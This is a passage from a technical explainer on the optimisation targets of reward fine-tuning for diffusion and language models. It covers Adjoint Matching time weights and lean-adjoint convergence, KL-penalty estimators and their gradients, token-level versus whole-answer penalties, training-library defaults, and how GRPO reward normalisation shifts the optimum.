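The last departure takes up one sentence in the paper. For numerical stability, Shin and colleagues multiply the reward term in the training target by

w(t) = (1 − t)^0.9 / t^1.5

and weight the squared error by 1/w(t). The factor is about 29 at t = 0.1, 1.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.15 at t = 0.9.

*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) distinguishes between weighting the whole squared error and weighting only the target in the original method. A positive weight on the whole squared error changes how much an error at each time matters but not which control solves the regression, so a flexible enough model reaches the same solution with any such weight. Weighting the target changes the solution. Beyler and Bach divide the target by a function of time and prove that the only critical point of the resulting loss is the best control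 for a different problem, in which that function multiplies the control cost.

In the efficient version, the inverse weight on the error cancels w(t) in the reward's contribution to each update, but it also divides the contributions of the control and the correction by w(t). The reward's contribution is therefore still off by a factor of w(t) relative to the other two. If w were constant, this would be the same as changing β. Because w varies, the factor generally changes the optimum in a way that depends on the reward.

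In the Gaussian example, with an exact score, perfect regression and noise-free sampling, the finished samples at the fixed point follow N(2 + ω, 1), where ω is an average of w(t) over time with weights proportional to (1 − t)/(N(t)√(t² + (1 − t)²)). Without rescaling, ω is 1 and the samples follow the intended N(3, 1). With the published formula, ω is infinite, because w grows too fast near t = 0. An implementation has to start at some later time, and its optimum depends on that choice. If the reward counts only from t = 0.1 onwards, ω is 2.0 and the mean is 4.0. If it counts from t = 0.01, ω is 7.3. A real network would probably move less, because the regression weight 1/w(t) vanishes near t = 0, so errors on the extreme early targets have little effect on training.

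With a linear reward, the error looks like a larger reward multiplier. Beyler and Bach's experiments show that a time weight can also have an effect that no multiplier could. They trained a model on two equally likely Gaussian clusters centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with variances of 0.25 and 0.5 respectively in each direction. The reward favoured points near the horizontal axis. The tilted distribution gives more probability to the narrower cluster, because more of its points are near the axis. With a reward multiplier of 4, that cluster gets 55% of the probability.

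Plain Adjoint Matching followed the theoretical curve closely, with the split becoming less even as the reward rose. At the highest rewards, the split was more uneven than predicted. Beyler and Bach then multiplied the penalty on control by 100,000 for the first half of the process or longer. The reward rose while the split stayed even, a combination that no tilted distribution for this reward can produce. When the higher penalty covered only the first quarter, the results stayed close to those of the plain method, because a sample's cluster was not yet determined by then.

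The effect was larger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with average brightness as the reward. At a brightness of 0.176, plain Adjoint Matching produced 18.0% zeros and 3.4% ones. A weighted run reached 0.180 with 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones. Beyler and Bach regard this as an improvement, since someone who asks for brighter digits rarely wants more zeros. They consider the tilted distribution the wrong target and state which problem they solve instead.

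Shin and colleagues' factor multiplies the reward but not the correction, so it does not fit Beyler and Bach's theorem exactly. It also works in the opposite direction, strengthening the reward early, when the broad content of an image is not yet determined. If the same mechanism applies, the factor would shift the mix of subjects and layouts more than the intended optimum does.

Such time weights are common. Lee and colleagues write many fine-tuning methods for image models as one regression, with one weight on the reward guidance and another on the squared error. Adjoint Matching leaves the guidance unweighted, but several other methods weight it. Lee and colleagues interpret these weights as compensation for times at which the guidance estimate is poor. Many methods that use reward gradients weaken the reward at the noisiest steps. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, reversing this and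 using a better gradient estimate made rewards rise faster. That is a good practical reason to choose a weight like w(t), but it concerns the speed of training, not its target. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) raises the related concern that, in methods that penalise changes in velocity, heuristic time weights loosen the connection to the KL penalty on finished samples.

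## Shortcuts that are exact only at the optimum

A corrected reward or terminal cost keeps the value of the intended objective for every policy. Adjoint Matching has a weaker guarantee because, to save computation, it drops terms from its training signal that average to zero at the optimal control but generally not elsewhere. Shin and colleagues sample half-finished images from finished ones, which is also exact only at the optimum. Neither shortcut moves the optimum when the control can be any function, but both change the path of training, which may not reach the optimum.

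### The adjoint state

Let V_u(x, t) be the expected future cost from state x at time t under the current control u. (The value function V is the lowest such cost.) The full adjoint state a(t), of which Adjoint Matching uses a simplified version, measures how the remaining cost of one path would change if the state at time t moved slightly and the later noise stayed the same. Averaged over all paths through x, it equals ∇V_u(x, t). It equals ∇g(X_1) at the end of the path, and earlier values follow from solving this equation backwards:

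da/dt = −(∇b)ᵀa − (∇u)ᵀ(u + σᵀa).

The first term reflects how a small move changes the later base drift. The second reflects how the move changes the later control, which affects both the control cost and the rest of the path.

The regression loss is the average over paths of ½ ∫ |u(X_t, t) + σᵀa(t)|² dt. Training holds the simulated paths and their adjoint states fixed and adjusts only the control u that appears directly in the loss. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, with the full adjoint state, the gradient of this loss equals the gradient of the original control cost.

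### The lean adjoint

The lean adjoint, ã, leaves out the second term:

dã/dt = −(∇b)ᵀã.

This is the backward equation in the Adjoint Matching procedure above. It saves computation because it does not require the derivative of the control with respect to the state.

The omitted term contains the regression error, u + σᵀa. At the optimal control, this error averages to zero at every state and time, so the omitted term does too. The omitted term is also zero at the start of fine-tuning, when the control is zero everywhere. In between, the lean and full signals generally differ.

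Suppose a process starts at x = 1 with no base drift, σ = 1 and a terminal cost of x²/2. The table shows each regression's target control at the start of the path.

| Current control | Current value at the start | Target, full adjoint | Target, lean adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.55X | −0.55 | −0.516 | −0.577 |
| −X | −1 | −0.568 | −0.368 |
| −X/(2 − t), the optimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

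In the second row, the full adjoint gives an update that weakens the control, while the lean adjoint gives one that strengthens it. The lean update can therefore move the control at a given state in the opposite direction from the true gradient.

The lean version still trained better in practice. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared it with the continuous adjoint method, which uses the full adjoint state, at the same reward multiplier and roughly equal training time. With noise-free sampling, the lean adjoint raised PickScore from 18.15 to 19.76 and lowered diversity from 56.5 to 37.2. The full adjoint raised PickScore to 18.98 and lowered diversity to 48.4. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, so a gap this large suggests that at least one of them had not reached it.

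### Fixed point, uniqueness and convergence

Three claims about an update rule are easy to confuse:

1. The intended optimum is a fixed point, so training that reaches it stays there.
2. It is the only fixed point, so training cannot settle anywhere else.
3. Training converges to it from the starting point that developers use.

The first claim does not imply the second. In the two-answer example, the policy "always A" never samples B, so a policy gradient leaves it unchanged, even though the optimal policy chooses B with probability 0.119.

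The first two claims together do not imply the third, as the earlier rule that doubled the distance from the optimum showed. Smaller steps would not fix that rule, because each step points away from the optimum. They do fix this one, which also doubles the distance but switches sides:

x ← x* − 2(x − x*).

The update's only fixed point is x*, but repeating the update can move away from it. With x* = 2, a run that starts at 0 goes to 6, then −6, then 18, getting further from 2 at each step. If each step moves only a quarter of the way to the new value, the run goes to 1.5, then 1.875, and converges to 2.

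A small enough gradient step lowers an ordinary loss unless the gradient is already zero. The lean regression lacks this guarantee because its paths and targets change with the control, so no fixed quantity has to fall from one update to the next. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues refer to "provable convergence to the tilted distribution", but their theorem about the lean loss concerns its critical points (the controls at which its gradient is zero), not whether training reaches them.

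In the example above, the control does converge if each round solves the lean regression exactly. Its value at the start of the path goes from 0 to −1, −0.368, −0.531 and −0.495, approaching −0.5. *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle* (2026) interprets adjoint matching as a form of successive approximations, an algorithm that alternates between simulating paths, solving the adjoint equation and improving the control. The algorithm's convergence is well studied for deterministic problems, but the algorithm is hard to carry over directly to stochastic ones because the adjoint equation in the standard stochastic theory has an extra unknown random term.

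### What the uniqueness proof assumes

The proof for the lean loss in Domingo-Enrich and colleagues has four steps:

1. At a critical point û, the control equals the average of −σᵀã given the current state. The regression error û + σᵀã therefore averages to zero, and so does its product with (∇û)ᵀ.
2. This product has the same form as the omitted term, so adding it back changes no averages. The average of ã then satisfies the same backward equation as the average of the full adjoint.
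3. That equation has only one solution, so the two averages are equal and û = −σᵀ∇V_û.
4. Substituting this into the equation for V_û gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. If that equation has a unique solution, V_û equals V and û is optimal.

The first step holds at any critical point of the lean loss. The proof uses this to rule out critical points other than the optimum, even though the lean adjoint has the correct average only at the optimum.

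The proof assumes that the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation has a unique solution and that V_û is smooth enough to satisfy it. The third step also needs limits on how steeply the drift varies with the state. The equation in that step contains the derivatives of both the base drift and the control, but the proof keeps only those of the base drift. Assuming that both sets of derivatives have finite second moments would fix this, though the result would then exclude controls that vary too steeply with the state.

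The most important assumption in practice is that the control can be any function of state and time. *A Sample-Wise Adjoint Regression Framework for Mean-Field Control* (2026) proves a similar uniqueness result for the full adjoint in a related problem, but states that the result does not apply when controls are restricted to a particular class, such as neural networks. *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (2026) cautions that the critical-point calculation does not show that a stationary point in a network's weights is globally optimal.

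The lean loss is guaranteed to have the same optimum only when the model can represent the optimal control. Suppose the model in the example can represent only controls of the form −kX with a constant k. The cost is lowest at k = 0.691, where the full regression is also stationary, but the lean regression converges to k = 0.707. This adds only about 0.0001 to a total cost of 0.605.

### Rebuilding the path from its endpoints

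The second shortcut avoids simulating the path with noise. *Adjoint Sampling* defines the reciprocal projection, which keeps the joint distribution of a path's two endpoints and fills in the middle using the base process. If the base process is memoryless or starts from a single point, a training state can be drawn using only the finished sample. *Hard-Constrained Sampling on Embedded Riemannian Manifolds via Adjoint Schrödinger Bridges* describes this operation as keeping the current model's final distribution and replacing the distribution of earlier states given the final state.

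At the optimum, the projection changes nothing, because reweighting paths by their final samples does not change the distribution of a path's middle given its ends. For other controls, the projection generally does change the paths. Suppose a process without base drift starts at 0, and a partly trained control pushes it at +1 for the first half of the time and −1 for the second. The average state halfway through is 0.5, but paths rebuilt from the endpoints average 0 there.

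Shin and colleagues describe the regression target as exact for any control, even though the sampling is not. Each individual target is exact, because their formula gives the correct lean adjoint for a given finished sample. But the regression learns an average over the finished samples paired with a given state, and rebuilding the paths changes which samples are paired with which states. Shin and colleagues claim only that the optimal control is a fixed point, and they state that convergence "is not guaranteed in general".

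Convergence can depend on the strength of the reward, as a Gaussian example shows. The process starts at 0 with no base drift and σ = 1, and the terminal cost is cx²/2, so the intended final variance is 1/(1 + c). In each round, the learner draws finished samples, rebuilds their paths and solves the regression exactly.

| c | Intended variance | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
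|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.432 | 0.517 | 0.496 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0263 | 0.0061 | 0.0183 |

With c = 1, the variance is almost correct after four rounds. With c = 100, it keeps swinging between about half and twice the intended value. Close to the optimum, each round removes only about 7% of the error. Real training takes many small steps instead of solving each regression exactly, which should damp the swings. An evaluator should still check that a run with a strong reward converges, because the right fixed point does not guarantee that it will.

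### Extensions to discrete and deterministic problems

Papers from 2026 extend adjoint matching to text models with discrete states and to image models without sampling noise. These papers prove different parts of the three claims.

| Method | Optimum is a fixed point | It is the only one | Training reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint Matching, full or lean | Proved | Proved for unrestricted controls | No theorem |
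| Efficient Adjoint Matching | Shown for the idealised method | No theorem | Not guaranteed |
| Discrete, full adjoint | Proved | Proved | Too costly to run |
| Discrete, practical estimator | Holds in the limit of many samples | Holds in the same limit | Measured on a small grid |
| Deterministic | Shown for a different objective | No theorem | No theorem |

Costs can't be differentiated with respect to discrete states, so instead So and colleagues compare the future costs of different texts. Their update takes the earlier formula for the optimal jump rate and replaces V with V_u, which depends on the current model. They prove that the optimal rate is the only fixed point of this update and the only critical point of a matching loss built on a discrete version of the full adjoint. But computing that adjoint requires V_u, which the adjoint is meant to estimate.

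The difficult terms vanish at the optimum, which leaves a simpler adjoint. Its average is correct if the finished texts come from the optimal model, which is not available during training. Adjoint Matching uses texts from the current model and lets the error shrink as training proceeds. Another option, from So and colleagues, is to correct for the difference by weighting each sample. They prove that the resulting estimate approaches the correct value as the number of samples grows.

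In that limit, the target equals the optimal rate for any current model that can produce every text the optimal model can produce. With finitely many samples, the estimate is generally biased because it divides by a sample average. At the optimum, all the weights in that average are equal, so even one sample gives the exact answer. Elsewhere, the error shrinks with more samples.

So and colleagues tested convergence on a 91-by-91 grid, which is small enough to compute the optimum exactly. Their method's divergence from the optimum fell steadily, while that of two competing methods levelled off. They also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a text model that fills in masked tokens. Its accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles rose from 11.5% to 89.2%, compared with 23.8% for D1, an earlier method. This is a large practical gain, but it doesn't show how close the model came to the optimum.

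**Deterministic control.** The method of Guo and colleagues does not aim for the exact tilted distribution, so its fixed point belongs to a different objective. Their derivation uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, which gives a condition that every optimal control must satisfy but that other controls can satisfy too. Suppose a noise-free process starts at 0 with no base drift, a running cost of half the squared control and a terminal cost of (x² − 1)². Zero control satisfies the condition because the terminal cost has zero slope at 0, but its total cost is 1, compared with 0.4375 for steering to either 0.866 or −0.866. Training that begins with zero control would receive no signal to leave 0. The uniqueness proof for Adjoint Matching does not apply here, because without noise the value function has a kink at 0, where the two optimal controls have equal cost.

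Guo and colleagues also shorten the calculation by computing the adjoint over only the last few steps. On FLUX.2-Klein, a 4-billion-parameter image model, using only the last of 20 steps cut each update from 345 seconds to 32. This changes the problem, because the control can no longer act early in the path. In the Gaussian example where noise-free control moved the mean by 1.57, control over only the last tenth of the path would move it by 0.11.

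The shortened method nevertheless scored higher on HPSv2, the preference model used as the reward. It raised the score from 0.290 to 0.413 using one step, while the full method raised it to 0.382 using all 20. Guo and colleagues note that errors accumulate when the calculation covers the whole path, so the full method may have stopped further from its optimum. For a fixed training budget, the shortened method may well be the better choice, even though it solves a more restricted problem.

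## Estimating the KL penalty from samples

For an image model, the penalty on each step has an exact formula. For a language model, the exact penalty is a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the answers they sample during training. Training uses only the gradient of this estimate, which can be wrong even when the estimate itself is accurate. As a result, one common implementation has a different optimum from the intended objective, and another applies no penalty.

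### Three estimators

Draw an answer y from the current policy π, and let w = π_ref(y)/π(y). John Schulman described three estimates of KL(π, π_ref) in a widely cited blog post:

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = ½ (log w)²
- k3 = w − 1 − log w

k1 is the quantity that the KL divergence averages, so it is unbiased, meaning that its average over samples equals the true value. However, it is noisy, and it is negative whenever the reference gives the sampled answer a higher probability than the policy does. k3 adds w − 1, which averages to zero because Σ π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1. This keeps k3 unbiased, makes it non-negative and usually reduces the noise. k2 is also non-negative, but it is biased.

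At the optimum of the two-answer example with the even reference, k1 and k3 both average 0.328, which is the true divergence, while k2 averages 0.264. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.65 for k1 and 0.53 for k3.

### Why the gradient has two terms

The average of an estimate k is Σ π(y)k(y), and both factors depend on the model's weights. By the product rule,

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

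The first term comes from the change in the estimate for a fixed answer, and the second from the change in how often the policy produces that answer. Training software treats the sampled answers as fixed, so adding βk to the loss gives only the first term. Subtracting βk from the reward gives only the second, because a policy gradient multiplies each answer's reward by ∇log π without differentiating the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* analyses the estimators in this way, as do Tang and Munos.

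In the loss, the three estimators have very different gradients:

- **k1:** ∇k1 = ∇log π(y). Its average is Σ π(y) × ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0, so the penalty vanishes on average, whatever the value of β. Only noise remains.
- **k2:** ∇k2 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y), which is k1 ∇log π. Since the first term for k1 is zero, the average of k1 ∇log π is the whole gradient of KL(π, π_ref). k2 therefore has the right gradient despite its biased value.
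- **k3:** ∇k3 = (1 − w) ∇log π(y). The 1 contributes zero on average, which leaves −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y). This is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), the divergence in the opposite order.

The next table shows each estimator's average value and gradient at the intended optimum of the two-answer example. The gradients are with respect to the log-odds of A. A positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference, and a negative one pushes it away.

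| Estimator | Average value | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.328 | 0 | 0.210 |
| k2 | 0.264 | 0.210 | −0.091 |
| k3 | 0.328 | 0.381 | −0.171 |
| Exact KL | 0.328 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

For k1 and k3, the two gradients add up to the correct 0.210, so using either estimator in both places at once also works.

### The optimum that k3 leads to

With k3 in the loss, training maximises E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π_ref, π). To find the best policy, add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

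r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) − λ = 0, so π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)).

This is the optimum given earlier for the reversed penalty. In the two-answer example with the even reference, λ is 1.309 and A has a probability of 0.809 instead of 0.881. With the reference at (0.1, 0.9), λ is 1.085 and A has a probability of 0.585 instead of 0.451.

The intended optimum always multiplies the reference's odds in favour of A by 7.4. The reversed penalty multiplies them by λ/(λ − 1), which is 4.2 with the even reference and 12.7 when A is rare. It therefore boosts A less than intended with the even reference, but boosts rare, high-scoring answers more than intended.

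This is a concern when the reward is imperfect. In the earlier example of a faulty judge, the reference produces bad outputs 1% of the time. At β = 0.5, the intended optimum produces them 7% of the time, and the optimum under the reversed penalty produces them 51% of the time. Even if the reference produced them only once in a million answers, the reversed optimum would still produce them about half the time. This is because KL(π_ref, π) mainly penalises a policy for making the reference's usual answers less likely. Halving the probability of every ordinary answer adds log 2, or 0.693, to the penalty, no matter how rarely the reference gives the answers that replace them.

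At β = 0.1, the reversed penalty is the safer of the two, with 90% bad outputs against 99.6%.

### What happens in training

Tang and Munos tested this on problems with 100 possible answers, where they could compute both optima. With k3 in the loss, drawing more samples per update brought the final policy closer to the reversed optimum, while its distance from the intended optimum levelled off. With the correct gradient, more samples kept bringing the policy closer to the intended optimum. They also tested each estimator without a reward, using it only to reduce the divergence. Putting k1 in the loss increased the divergence instead, probably because the noise moved the weights at random.

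They also show that the penalty from k3 is accidental, because its strength depends entirely on the term w − 1, which was added only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant c leaves the estimate unbiased, but when the estimate is used in the loss, its gradient becomes c times that of KL(π_ref, π).

Tang and Munos found code that differentiates KL estimates in this way in the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct. They also found the same approach in the pseudocode for GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt relative to one another, and in later papers that borrowed from it.

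The effect depends on how far the model is from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They suggest that the model stayed close enough to the reference for the two orders of the divergence to nearly agree. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which it differed from greatly at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 did little to reduce it.

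### Reward or loss

Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They began with two small models of binary sequences, in which the probability of each bit depends on the number of ones so far, because they could compute the exact gradient for these models. They ran 200 trials of 1,000 sequences for each setting. Only k1 in the reward had a consistently low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest bias.

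They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Placement | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Reversed divergence for each token | Stable |

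The collapse with k3 in the reward makes sense, because the penalty's gradient is that of KL(π, π_ref) − KL(π_ref, π). Subtracting this difference from the reward gives an objective with no maximum, since it grows without limit as the policy's probability of any one of the reference's answers approaches zero. In training, an answer that the policy has almost stopped producing has a very large w, so it receives a very large penalty whenever it is sampled, which lowers its probability further.

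k3 in the loss, by contrast, trained stably on both models. It also stabilised asynchronous training, in which the model learns from answers that older versions of itself produced. The reversed divergence is a real penalty with a well-defined optimum, so k3 in the loss can be a reasonable choice for a developer who wants that objective. The mistake is to report the result as a solution to the intended one.

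k1 in the reward still led to better models. At β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues measured its average relative gain over k3 in the loss:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

In a shorter run, they put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient. Both versions did better than using k3 only in the loss.

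These results favour the correct gradient, but they do not show that a better optimum caused the gains. Lower values of β also raised scores, and in a separate test on code reasoning the model did best with no penalty. Using k3 in the loss may have imposed a stronger penalty at the same β, which would fit the finding that the resulting policies had higher entropy (more varied output) and a lower KL(π_ref, π). Shah and colleagues say that these measurements do not directly explain the difference in performance.

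### Penalties on tokens and on whole answers

Most training code applies the estimator to each token separately. The divergence between two models' whole answers equals the expected sum of their per-token divergences, so a token-level penalty can have the right value. But its gradient is incomplete because it leaves out how each token changes the text that follows, and therefore the later penalties.

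Let d_t be log(π/π_ref) for token t, given the text before it, and let π_t be the policy's probability for that token. The two gradients are

whole answer: E[ Σ_t (d_t + d_{t+1} + … + d_T) ∇log π_t ],

token by token: E[ Σ_t d_t ∇log π_t ].

The first includes all later penalties but leaves out earlier ones, because a token cannot affect them and so they contribute zero on average. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) likewise splits the gradient exactly into an effect on the current token and an effect on future ones.

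The earlier two-token example shows the difference. In it, the reward after A is 1 or 0 depending on the second token, while the reward after B is always 0.5.

| Penalty gradient | Probability of A first | Probability of reward 1 after A |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.607 | 0.881 |
| Token by token, k2 in the loss | 0.682 | 0.881 |
| Token by token, k3 in the loss | 0.642 | 0.809 |

After A, the best policy gets an average reward of 0.881 but incurs a penalty of 0.164 on the second token, so A's value is 0.717. The token-level gradient omits that later penalty from the first token's update, so it overestimates A's value. Like the policy gradient with the missing discount factor, this update is not the gradient of any objective, because its mixed derivatives do not match.

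*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives a related condition for methods that improve each token's distribution separately. The product of the token-level optima equals the whole-answer optimum only if their accumulated normalising constants are the same for every answer, which is generally not the case. Replacing the usual estimate of each token's advantage with an optimal value that includes future penalties recovers the whole-answer optimum.

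Which estimator is stable also depends on whether the penalty is computed per token or over the whole answer. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains text models that fill in masked tokens in any order, so it has to apply the estimators to whole answers. On Sudoku puzzles, training collapsed with k1, stagnated at a low reward with k3, and was stable with k2. Over a whole answer, w is the product of many token ratios and can become very large. For example, 200 tokens with a ratio of 1.05 each give a w of about 17,000. Evidence that k3 is stable in the loss therefore applies only to token-level penalties.

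Researchers disagree about whether the penalty works better at the level of the whole answer or the token. In the imitation experiment by Tang and Munos, the whole-answer gradient reduced the divergence faster than any token-level one, especially with noise reduction. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, recommend token-level penalties for long reasoning tasks. On seven question-answering datasets, WARP, an earlier method with a whole-answer penalty, averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. This compares complete methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Noise is a plausible reason for the gap, since the whole-answer gradient adds up log ratios over thousands of tokens. If so, the token-level version may train better despite its different target.

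### Fixes proposed in 2026

Zhang and Ba correct the token-level gradient by multiplying the estimate by π/sg(π), where sg ("stop gradient") means that a quantity is treated as a constant when taking gradients. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log π, which supplies the missing second term. Applying it to k3 gives an estimator called k3++, and applying it to a constant copy of k1 gives k4. Both have the right value and gradient for each token, but neither includes the effect on later tokens. The corrected losses in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) have the same limitation, since their derivation leaves out the effect on the preceding text.

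Zhang and Ba's main proposal, Top-k KL, computes the penalty exactly for the k most likely tokens and estimates the rest from one sampled token. Simply adding the two parts again gives the right value but the wrong gradient, which moves probability from the likely tokens to the unlikely ones. An extra term with zero value removes this bias.

In the experiments, the most accurate gradient did not give the best model. The unbiased Top-k penalty averaged 36.4% on the question-answering datasets. Deliberately adding the bias back to keep the output varied raised this to 42.5%, and the reversed divergence reached 42.3%. A developer who cares only about test scores might reasonably choose either the biased penalty or the reversed divergence. These runs used a reference that slowly follows the policy, so they had no fixed tilted distribution as their target.

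Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, restore the missing future penalties. Their method, FRPO, computes GRPO's usual score for each answer and then subtracts β times the sum of the log ratios from the current token to the end. This takes about ten extra lines of code and no extra model runs. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts solved a problem:

| Model and test | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
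|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 22.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 46.5% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 50.9% | 42.2% |

FRPO won on all six tests with the largest model, but its results on the two smaller models were mixed.

Putting the penalty in the reward is simpler, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, recommends it until libraries adopt a corrected k3. But in Yao and colleagues' experiments, this placement made all three models collapse. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, so a penalty inside the reward changes the scale of the whole signal. Shah and colleagues found the same placement stable with a method that only subtracts an average, so the advice depends on how the algorithm processes rewards. *What Broke & Why* also treats k1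 in the reward as equivalent to k2 in the loss. The two are equivalent if the whole answer is one action, but a token-level k2 loss omits the penalties from later tokens.

### What training libraries do by default

Many developers never choose an estimator, because their library's defaults set one or turn the penalty off. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, from mid-2026, gives TRL's default β as zero, which means no KL penalty, and cites several studies in which GRPO worked well without one. If a developer sets β above zero, TRL adds k3 to the loss. TRL's *Paper Index* describes an optional setting, `use_bias_correction_kl`, that turns on a bias correction. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* also lists a default β of zero, and at that value the software does not load the reference model.

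In verl, another popular library, the KL loss is off by default, but the GRPO guide, reproduced in nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, tells users to turn it on. With the loss on, the estimator in verl's *Config Explanation* is k3, named "low_var_kl", with a weight of 0.001. Users can add a plus sign to the estimator's name to combine the value of k3 with the correct gradient of k2. This option was documented but crashed at the first training step that used it until April 2026, when MaxwellJryao (2026), in *[algo] fix*, repaired it and added a test that the gradient of "k3+" matches that of k2.

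Setting β to zero by default may be reasonable when a program can check every answer, but it removes a safeguard when the reward comes from a learned model. TRL also records the divergence from the reference model only when β is not zero, so the default can hide how far the policy has moved.

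## Normalised rewards and reused samples

GRPO changes the rewards in the intended objective as well as the penalty. To avoid training a value model, it rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which changes the best policy. Developers also save computation by generating the answers with a faster, older or less precise copy of the model, then training as if the current model had generated them.

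### Comparison within a group

A policy gradient is less noisy if the algorithm first subtracts a baseline, the reward it expected for that prompt. Older methods predict the baseline with a value model, a second network that can be as large as the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) instead samples G answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

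where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for the algorithm's stationary policies, which maximise GRPO's objective when the samples come from the policy itself. Let a(y) be the average advantage of answer y in a group whose other members come from π. Because advantages sum to zero within a group, their condition simplifies to

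π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β).

The factor 1/(1 − a(y)/β) replaces exp(r(y)/β) in the tilted distribution. The function changes because GRPO's penalty has the gradient of the reversed divergence, and its input changes from r(y) to a(y) because GRPO normalises the rewards.

In a group of two, the better answer always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. A reward gap of 0.001 therefore counts as much as a gap of 100, and only the chance of winning a pairwise comparison matters. In a very large group, the advantage a(y) is the reward minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation σ, both taken under the policy. The effective penalty weight is therefore βσ.

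If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is right with probability p, then σ = √(p(1 − p)). σ is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.3 at p = 0.9 and about 0.1 at p = 0.99, so the penalty weakens as the model improves. Vojnovic and Yun show that, with two possible answers and large groups, the better answer has a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however rare it was under the reference. At β = 0.04, TRL's default when they wrote, this lower bound is 99.8%.

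### Which changes restore the optimum

Vojnovic and Yun consider two changes. One makes the penalty's gradient equal to that of KL(π, π_ref), and the other subtracts the group mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Together they give nearly the standard objective, but the reward is still multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, because each answer counts towards its own group's mean. Multiplying the advantages by G/(G − 1) removes this factor.

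The table shows these changes applied to the two-answer example with the even reference and β = 0.5, first with the original reward gap of 1 and then with a gap of 0.1.

| Version | Probability of A, gap 1 | Probability of A, gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended optimum | 0.881 | 0.550 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Very large groups, only the penalty corrected | 1 | 1 |
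| Both changes, groups of eight | 0.852 | 0.544 |
| Both changes, advantages multiplied by 8/7 | 0.881 | 0.550 |

Correcting only the penalty makes the problem worse here. As A becomes more likely, σ shrinks and the normalised reward grows faster than the penalty can offset. Mixed policies satisfy the stationary condition only when β is above about 1.51, and then there are two.

In the earlier example of a faulty judge, GRPO with large groups produces bad outputs 80% of the time at β = 0.5, compared with 7% for the intended optimum and 51% with the reversed penalty alone. If the judge scored all good outputs alike and bad outputs only 0.01 points higher, instead of 1 point, the intended optimum would produce bad outputs 1.02% of the time, barely more often than the reference does. GRPO would still produce them 80% of the time, because normalisation turns any consistent preference, however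 slight, into a strong one.

### Length and difficulty

Without a KL penalty, rescaling each prompt's reward does not change the best policy overall, but it changes how a limited model trades off performance on one prompt against another. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such biases in GRPO, assuming β = 0 throughout.

The first comes from dividing each answer's loss by its length. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so wrong ones have an advantage of −1. Each token of a 100-token wrong answer then has a weight of −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token one has a weight of −0.001. Training penalises each token of a long wrong answer less, so the model's wrong answers grow longer. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

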